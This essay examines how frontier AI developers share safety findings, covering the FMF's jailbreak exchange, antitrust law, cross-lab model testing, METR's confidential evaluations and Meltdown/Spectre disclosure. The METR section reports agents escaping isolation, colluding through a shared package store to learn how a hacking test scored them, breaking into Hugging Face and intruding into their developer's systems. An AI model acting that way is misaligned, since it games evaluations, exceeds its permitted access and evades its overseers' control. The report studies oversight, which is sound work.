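The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information". It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests in cybersecurity or biology that could help either a defender or an attacker. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

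These statements come from the FMF itself, which its members fund. They don't say how many items were shared, name any improvement that resulted, or give an example of a company telling its rivals that a new model had become dangerous. The members may have exchanged such findings, since the February update claims success for all three categories, but jailbreaks probably make up most of what they share. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is a problem for all of them. The company that discloses it gives away little, and the others can block it without learning how anyone else's model was built, whereas disclosing a capability finding would show rivals that the company is ahead.

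OpenAI's warning about Astra in August 2026 would have been a good test of the agreement. But the FMF's standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists no publication on the subject after May 12, so there is no official account of whether the other five members heard about Astra through the agreement before the public did.

The FMF hasn't published the contract either, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains a residuals clause, how long its duties last, or whether a member that breaks the use limits faces damages, expulsion or only reputational harm. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post about safety work that AI companies keep to themselves, said that it was unclear how binding the commitment was and that the agreement didn't appear to cover methods for making dangerous models safer. The later mention of shared "safety protocols" is mildly reassuring on the second point.

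The FMF has reported no leaks or misuse. It hasn't said how it would detect either, and it hasn't described any audit of how recipients use the information. Only the signatories have read the agreement's terms, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that suspected misuse could do more than stop sharing.

In February, the FMF planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build more channels to governments. In May, it still described both as future work. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the FMF's executive director gave to a House subcommittee on June 4, lists the same six members.

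Sending a warning to more recipients would make it more useful but also more likely to leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a given file. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is then 1 − 0.98^*n*, or about 10% for the five other members and 26% for fifteen recipients. It would make sense to send jailbreaks to the larger group and keep detailed attack methods in the smaller one, particularly if new participants had less experience guarding secrets.

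### Sharing about distillation

The most specific report of what companies share through the FMF is about model copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were exchanging information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes adversarial when a competitor does it at scale against the terms of service.

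A company that spreads its queries over thousands of accounts at three developers may not stand out to any of them. If the developers compare suspicious payment details, network addresses and patterns of questions, they should have a better chance of recognising that one company controls the accounts.

Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could use it to speed up their own AI development, and anyone could misuse a distilled model that its makers released openly. The companies therefore have a real safety reason to prevent distillation, but they also have an obvious commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their products.

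That makes distillation a favourable case for sharing. The three companies face the same outside party, and none has to reveal how good its next model is or how it was trained. Their cooperation suggests that the FMF's channel works and that people use it. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would give OpenAI a valuable elicitation method.

Cooperation against copying may also create a legal risk that a warning about a dangerous model doesn't. A company that studies the shared evidence and decides on its own to close an account is enforcing its own terms. But if the companies agree not to serve a certain customer, that customer might accuse them of an illegal boycott. Meserole asked for official guidance on distillation, saying it "would be especially valuable".

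### When an exchange among rivals breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains how courts apply it to AI developers. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their motives or benefits. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

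Exchanging information is not usually a *per se* offence, but it can help rivals collude even without an explicit deal. If two companies know each other's future prices, neither needs to fear that the other will undercut it. Felstead lists future pricing, product strategies and data on particular customers as sensitive, and says a safety exchange might inadvertently reveal projected release dates. Even access to a rival's unreleased model could let a company infer the rival's commercial plans.

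Suppose developer A writes to its rival B: "Our next model can break into a company network by itself. It succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. We will launch it in October, to large customers only, at twice the current price." The first two sentences are a safety warning. The third would worry any competition lawyer, because it tells a rival A's commercial plans. But B has a decent safety reason to want the October date, which shows how long everyone has to prepare. A would do better to give the date to a government office, or to tell B only that the matter is urgent.

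B's actions after receiving the message can be riskier than the message itself. Felstead examines a scheme for coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop similar work too. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, without an agreement. If they sign a contract to pause, a court could well treat it as a *per se* illegal restriction of output. Using a common outside auditor might improve their chances of a rule-of-reason hearing. If a law requires the pause, obeying it breaks no competition rule.

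A can therefore warn B, and B can delay its product. But A shouldn't offer to hold back its own product if B does the same. The public would see only two delays after a private conversation, so B should test its own model and record why it decided to wait. Courts don't infer a conspiracy merely because companies behave alike, but a dated test result would be a better defence than that principle.

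The agreement's narrow scope helps with antitrust concerns. Its three categories exclude prices, customers and launch plans, so a member that sent them would be breaking the rules of the exchange. The nine permitted uses exist to protect the discloser's secrets, but they are also written evidence of the exchange's purpose, which matters under the rule of reason.

A neutral host can help police what rivals share. The FMF reports that it has built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, and that it brings together the teams working on technical solutions. It hasn't published the procedure. A cautious host would have a lawyer read each submission, remove dates and customer names, and pass the rest to safety researchers but not sales managers. These steps alone don't make the exchange lawful, because rivals can also collude through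 a trade body.

An NDA gives no immunity from antitrust law, because two companies can't agree between themselves to set aside a law that protects their customers. Confidentiality may even look bad, since investigators look for secret contact between competitors. The NDA also wouldn't keep the file out of a lawsuit. A court could order A and B to produce it, normally with restrictions on who may read it, and a plaintiff's experts could then study the method that A used the NDA to protect.

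The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring such a lawsuit under federal law, and private plaintiffs may win three times their losses. Private plaintiffs can also sue quickly. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI soon endorsed it. By September 21, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) had reported an antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California claim that the four companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier".

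The suit challenges an alleged agreement to slow down, not the FMF's exchange of findings. The plaintiffs will have to show that public statements of support amounted to an agreement. Still, a company lawyer who reads about the suit might well advise a safety team to share less with its counterparts than the law allows.

### Whether sharing needs a safe harbour

Meserole's testimony suggests that the uncertainty is more than theoretical. Fifteen months after the members signed, he asked, as head of the FMF, which runs the exchange, for "clear guidance about what types of security-related information can be shared" under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to government agencies might become public. He presented these as priorities rather than requesting a particular bill, because the FMF has a policy against lobbying.

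Export controls can also restrict sharing. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. AI developers employ researchers from all over the world, and Google DeepMind is based in London. A file that explains how a model helped to design a chemical weapon might count as controlled technology. One developer could then need a licence to send another a warning that competition law allows, and an NDA can't provide that licence.

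The argument for special protection from antitrust law starts from the fact that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear being sued over it. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that companies under commercial pressure may decide that cooperation isn't worth the legal cost and the damage to their reputation, even though he thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge. A company that warns others gains only part of the benefit but would pay all of its own legal bills.

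The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint research project under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the authorities, it can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Its definition of a joint venture includes exchanging and analysing research information, which could cover sharing test methods. The definition excludes agreements on marketing, and exchanges about prices or sales that the project doesn't reasonably need.

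In 2015 Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted companies from antitrust law when exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers research shared between AI developers. The exemption fits fairly well for a report that a real attacker used B's model, less well for A's discovery that its own unreleased model is good at hacking, and hardly at all for a finding about biological weapons.

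Felstead wants a similar exemption for AI. One possible template is a draft by the Law Reform Institute, which would protect the exchange of information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk". The institute also proposes letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop companies from using the exemption as cover for anticompetitive conduct. In the Senate, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), it would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured such a provision in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, though,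 Congress looked unlikely to pass any of the AI proposals before the end of 2026.

Others doubt that the companies need any of this. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to asking antitrust agencies to weigh competition against safety, because they have no safety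 expertise and would soon face requests to consider other social goals too.

However, the Chamber had asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. An exemption for that would permit the kind of agreement competition lawyers worry about most. An exemption for passing on test results would permit much less, and someone could consistently reject the first and accept the second. People also confuse the two exemptions in the wider debate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October the administration attacked a bid for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Further requests from the companies for permission to slow down together may make it harder to get a modest rule about warnings.

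Guidance would be quicker than legislation. The Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance and state in a "business review letter" whether it intends to object. The Department and the FTC could also replace their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines offered a "safety zone" to partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals. That wouldn't have helped the FMF much, because its six members would struggle to meet either test.

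Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing those guidelines, and his vote gave Felstead some hope of new ones. In September 2026, however, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

The choice between guidance and a statute depends largely on who is likely to sue. A favorable letter from the Justice Department does not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration can take a different view. Only Congress could stop AI users in Florida and California from suing over an exchange of warnings. A business review letter would probably be enough for the FMF's present activity, because an exchange that is limited to dangerous capabilities and excludes prices and dates looks defensible under the rule of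 reason. The case for a narrow statute gets stronger if members start routinely sharing results from unreleased models, since those reveal the most about their plans. Neither a letter nor a statute would address misuse.

### A standards body planned by three of the members

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun to cooperate more closely than the FMF's agreement requires. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were discussing a joint body before Amodei's essay. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two. Lehane said they had been in contact for several weeks.

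The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It had apparently not launched by early December.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

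SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify independent auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. Its planners hadn't decided who its members would be, whether it should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, and that some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry for open-model developers.

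Certified auditors could provide the checks that the FMF's agreement seems to lack. An auditor with access to B's records could check who opened A's file, whether anyone on a product team had used it, and what went into B's fine-tuning data. A would learn only whether B had kept to the permitted uses, so B wouldn't have to reveal its own secrets to a competitor. None of SAFA's functions reported so far clearly includes such audits, although the one about carrying out existing promises might cover them. The companies would also have to give SAFA some power to act on an auditor's findings, and Stan notes that they hadn't set out its enforcement powers.

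Their model is FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine its members and bar people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and this supervision has helped protect self-regulation in finance from antitrust claims. SAFA as planned would have no government supervisor. If it punished a developer for releasing a model too early, the developer could argue that three of its largest competitors had worked together to keep it out of the market.

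SAFA could also discourage the sharing that already happens. The FMF warned in May that if joining an information exchange can trigger a duty to file formal reports, companies will limit what they share. A developer that now tells five rivals about an odd test result before it understands the cause might wait if the same message could trigger the deadline for an incident report. SAFA's founders could avoid this by exempting early warnings sent through the FMF, but a company could then use a private warning to rivals to delay a formal report.

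## Letting a rival or an outside evaluator test the model: OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

Developer A can convince developer B without sending it a file, by letting B's staff question the model and see what it does. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a mild version of this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on August 27.

### The 2025 cross-tests

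OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers' software send questions to a model. It compared the results with those of four of its own models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models. If a filter blocks a dangerous question, the tester can't see how the model would have answered it.

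The Claude models did well when a user tried to override the instructions of whoever had set the model up. In one test, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 protected a hidden password every time. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and on some factual tests they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with abuse more readily than o3.

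Each company therefore let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products. Neither risked much, because customers were already using the models and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The companies' unreleased models stayed private, and testing through an API did not directly reveal how either company trained its models. Felstead counts the restriction to publicly released models as a possible shortfall.

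The tests also looked for bad tendencies more than dangerous abilities. OpenAI wanted to see what worrying things the models might attempt, and did not try to estimate how likely real harm was. The exercise is good evidence that two rivals can agree on access and publication, but weak evidence that a developer would let a rival test an unreleased model that can break into company networks.

### What access hides and what a tester still learns

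Letting B test A's model avoids part of Arrow's paradox because B can judge the model by its answers. B learns that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is, while A keeps its elicitation method and training data secret. B also doesn't have to trust A's account of the model.

But B's result depends on B's methods, and B might fail in a week to bring out an ability that took A months. OpenAI's report contains smaller examples of this problem. In one jailbreak test, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI's staff accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. Another test replayed conversations that people had designed to trip up OpenAI's models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on it. A could help B by sharing its own prompts, but that would disclose the method A was trying to protect by giving B access to the model.

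B also discloses its test questions to A, because B's staff send them through A's API to A's servers, where A could study them. A company with an excellent private test for hacking skill may therefore not want to run it there. A could promise to delete the questions unread, but then it would find it harder to notice if B misused its access.

B can also misuse what it learns from the test. It finds out where its rival's product is weak, which is useful to a sales team. It also collects the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. OpenAI's report printed several passages of Opus 4's reasoning. B could train its own model on this material, a practice called distillation. Limiting the number of questions would help, because distillation normally takes a great many, but a thorough safety test can also take a lot.

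### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's commercial access

A few weeks before the cross-test results appeared, the two companies disagreed over this kind of use. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic announced on August 1 that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of its terms of service. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the access allowed for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

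Anthropic's terms prohibited customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The article, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic said it would still allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

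Anthropic tried to separate safety testing from building a competing product, though the two can look the same from its side. Suppose an OpenAI engineer asks Claude a hundred questions about self-harm. Anthropic permits this if she wants to know whether Claude is safe, but she is arguably developing a competing product if she wants to make GPT-5 answer better than Claude. She may well want both, and she would ask the same questions for either purpose.

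Because Anthropic controlled OpenAI's access to its models, it could stop the use it objected to without first persuading a judge. Propel never had that remedy against Phillips 66, and a developer that hands over a document doesn't have it either. But Anthropic couldn't take back what OpenAI had already learned, and none of this shows that OpenAI misused the access it had for the cross-tests.

### An evaluator who passes on only a verdict

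A can also have an outside evaluator test the model instead of the rival. The evaluator examines the model and the confidential details, then tells others only what it concluded. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has done this for several leading companies. A government laboratory can do similar work under contract, and researchers have proposed automated evaluators that run inside sealed hardware.

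METR sells no competing model, so A's elicitation method is much less useful to METR than to B. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A therefore has less reason to worry that METR will misuse the method than that the method will leak.

METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes how the organisation tries to prevent leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

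Some of the slips METR warns about would be hard to catch with an ordinary NDA. If an employee confirms that METR does not have access to one company's new model, a listener can work out by elimination which company's model it does have. An employee who bets on AI progress in a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge and could also profit from it.

These rules make it harder to warn others about dangerous abilities. Suppose METR finds one in A's unreleased model and expects B's next model to have it too. METR restricts such findings to the researchers directly involved, so it couldn't simply tell B. An evaluator can help with a warning only if its contract allows it to share its conclusion.

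METR's earliest contracts apparently didn't allow it to share its findings with outsiders. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude was "all under NDA", and that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one formally expected the findings to affect whether the companies released the models. METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

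Later agreements allowed publication, subject to the developer's review. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 report on GPT-5. The cuts included some longer passages of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The terms improved again in early 2026, when METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them highly robust.

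But the companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought it was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. The right to withdraw is more worrying than the redactions, because a company is most likely to leave when the findings are bad. A reader who sees four companies named can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

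### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's most searching published investigation so far examined a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, sets out the terms.

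OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could cover, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked METR to add. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the data with OpenAI's models.

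OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit for METR. It gave the team about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps in OpenAI's draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a second set of 1,196 records, which partly overlapped with the first. METR couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had shut the model down.

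METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let METR quote only 30 of them in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used, and part of one agent's name.

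At the top of the report, METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This is a clever addition to a confidentiality agreement, because it lets the evaluator keep information secret while telling the public whether that information would change the verdict. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

Even with the cuts, a rival's safety team could learn a lot. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found each other through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them. A rival doesn't need any of OpenAI's training secrets to check whether its own agents could communicate through a similar store.

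The rival can't learn from the report why training produced agents like these. The rival would probably like to know this more than anything else before training its next model, and it is also the information OpenAI had most reason to protect. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry that would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

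### The objection that developers choose their examiner

In comments on the forum LessWrong about *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and could decline to invite METR next time. Another complained that the investigators had only seven questions and a few days of activity to look at. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team come back for more data, and that the result was much better than a report by OpenAI alone.

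METR accepted much of the criticism. It wrote that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls while drafting and redacting. In the earlier report on four companies, it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stood by its conclusions in both reports.

The critics are right about the incentives, but the August report contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI. OpenAI's control over the scope seems a more serious problem than its redactions, because METR can warn readers about an important cut but can't tell them what it would have found in the weeks it wasn't allowed to examine. It also can't report on incidents that developers never invite it to investigate, so the published investigations may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

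If an evaluator leaks, the developer's main remedy is to refuse it future access. The developer can do the same to an evaluator whose findings are accurate but embarrassing. An evaluator with several clients and independent funding can resist that pressure better than one that depends on a single company.

Developers have now promised to hire auditors, though on terms that don't yet answer the objection. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that made four commitments but set no deadlines. They agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum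 internal standards for technical safety controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. The published deadlines also don't specify what the auditors may see or whom they may tell. Those terms will determine whether a rival or the public hears about a dangerous finding, because even a thorough auditor might report only to the company that hired it. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but are not among the six signatories.

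### How learning a rival's level changes a race

Suppose B tests A's model or reads A's file, leaks nothing, and uses the information only for safety, as it promised. B's managers still know how good A's model is. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to study how such knowledge affects the risk of disaster.

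Two players, companies or states, compete to build a powerful technology. Each starts with a capability level *x*, drawn at random from a range that both know, and chooses how much to invest in safety, *s*. Safety slows a player down, so the player's performance is *x* − *s*. The player with the higher performance is more likely to win. More safety makes a disaster less likely, and a disaster hurts both players.

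The model compares three settings:

- **Unknown:** neither player knows any capability level, including its own.
- **Private:** each player knows only its own level.
- **Public:** both players know both levels.

The results depend heavily on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Emery and colleagues use a function of the difference between the two performances. A common function of this kind gives a player that leads by *d* a chance of winning equal to

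1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness and *d* is negative for a player that trails. The next table uses this function with invented numbers. It shows how much a player improves its chance of winning if it cuts its safety investment by 0.05 while its rival changes nothing.

| | The players are level | The player trails by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive race (*m* = 20) | From 50% to 73% | From 0.005% to 0.012% |
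| Noisy race (*m* = 2) | From 50% to 52% | From 27% to 29% |

In the decisive race, a player that discovers its rival is level has a strong reason to cut corners, and so does the rival. If both do, neither gains an advantage and both face more danger. A player that discovers it is far behind gains almost nothing by cutting corners, so the leader can be careful too. Learning a rival's level can therefore speed up a close race, but it can make both players more careful when one is far ahead.

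Armstrong and colleagues (2016) suggested that openness was often more dangerous, based on an earlier model in which even the tiniest lead guaranteed victory. Emery and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive and luck matters little. As luck matters more, the public setting becomes safer because most players invest more in safety, except those that know they are close. In the private setting, players don't know where they stand and keep taking risks.

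Emery and colleagues think real races are fairly noisy, since a developer can advance by adding computing power or finding better algorithms, and nobody can be sure which effort will succeed. That seems plausible for a single model release, but it is less clearly true if a small lead lets a company automate its own research and pull further ahead.

In this model, information is "public" if both players know it, even if nobody else does. A and B therefore move from the private setting to the public one when they exchange test results under an NDA, even if both keep it perfectly. If B learns that A is a year ahead, it might decide that it has time for another round of safety tests. If it learns that A is two weeks ahead, it might skip that round to release first. B would not have copied a prompt or broken a typical permitted-use clause in either case.

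The model leaves out the main benefit of a warning. It assumes the players already know how the risk of disaster depends on safety, but A's finding may be B's first sign that B's next AI system could be dangerous. That should make B more careful even in a close race. A finding can also correct an exaggerated fear of a rival. Emery and colleagues note that the US government kept working on the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

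A can try to warn B about the danger while revealing less about its own lead. An evaluator might tell B which ability to test for, without naming A or giving its score. METR already avoids inviting comparisons between companies, and asks its staff not to say that no developer is close to a given ability. But B would find a warning without A's name and score easier to dismiss.

A might also want B to promise not to speed up its own release in response, but that promise would carry the same kind of antitrust risk as a contract to pause.

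## Rivals who kept a dangerous flaw secret: Meltdown, Spectre and coordinated disclosure

Computer-security specialists have been telling competing companies about dangerous findings for decades. Someone who discovers a flaw in a product normally tells its maker in private, gives the maker time to prepare a repair, and then publishes. An agreement to keep a finding secret until a set date is called an embargo. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, usually allows 90 days. The developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, allow about a week for flaws in their own software.

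In 2017 a group of rivals kept a much longer embargo. On June 1 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about several processor flaws, later known as Meltdown and Spectre, according to Horn (2018), the team member who had found them. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. By timing how fast data come back, a malicious program can work out what is in the cache and so read passwords or encryption keys it has no right to see. Cloud computing was especially exposed because strangers' programs share the same machines.

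### Who knew, and when

According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, seven companies later told a US House committee that Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting them. Google's usual 90-day deadline would have expired in late August. Intel (2018) wrote to the committee that Google extended it to January 9, 2018, and that Intel told customers about the repairs only if they agreed to keep the information confidential until then. Intel therefore relied on contracts, while Google could publish the flaws if the chip makers took too long to fix them.

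Gleixner (2019), a Linux developer who worked on the repairs, fills in the sequence of events in *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, as does Kim (2018), an Arm executive, in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*.

| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| By mid-June | Companies that design their own chips on Arm's architecture |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others |
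| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other companies that distribute Linux |
| October | Linux's core developers, who heard part of the Meltdown story |
| December 21 | The same developers, who now heard about Spectre |
| January 3, 2018 | The public, six days ahead of schedule |

Intel and Arm both chose whom to tell mainly by who could help with the repair. Arm's other customers, which use its finished designs, learned of the flaws only in January because they had no repairs of their own to develop.

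Intel took secrecy too far with Linux. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, complained in a talk reported by eWeek (2018) that Intel dealt separately with Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical, never told Oracle, and didn't let the developers talk to each other until the last week of December. Companies that normally pool their work had each built a different solution. Gleixner counted three competing sets of fixes for Spectre and called them "all broken".

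### How outsiders worked it out

Linux developers write their code in public, so anyone could see their repair for Meltdown. From the end of October they posted changes that hid the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, from ordinary programs, and they removed explanatory comments from the code. But on December 20 the journalist Corbet (2017), in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, noticed that the change was going through in weeks, although a change of this size would normally take years of debate and this one would slow computers by about 5%. He thought it looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

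Over Christmas an AMD engineer told Linux's public mailing list that AMD's processors didn't need the repair, because they don't allow "speculative references" to protected memory. That wording suggested where the flaw in Intel's processors lay. On January 1 a blogger connected the repairs with the big cloud companies, and the next day The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) combined the clues for a wide audience. Google and the chip makers publicly disclosed the flaws on January 3.

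Intel called this a leak, but most of what The Register printed came from public code, emails and blog posts. Its reporters and the blogger didn't have to break an NDA to draw their conclusions. Other researchers were also finding the flaws independently. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished a working attack on December 3 and emailed Intel at once. According to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), Intel replied nine days later that it already knew, that the matter was top secret, and that the team could publish on a certain day. Intel was lucky that these researchers were willing to wait.

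An AI developer that acts on a confidential warning could give it away in much the same way. If developer B suddenly postpones a model and starts blocking a class of questions about network security, outsiders may guess what developer A told it. B can hide the reason for a delay more easily than Linux developers can hide code, but its customers will notice new refusals within hours.

### Chinese companies knew before the US government

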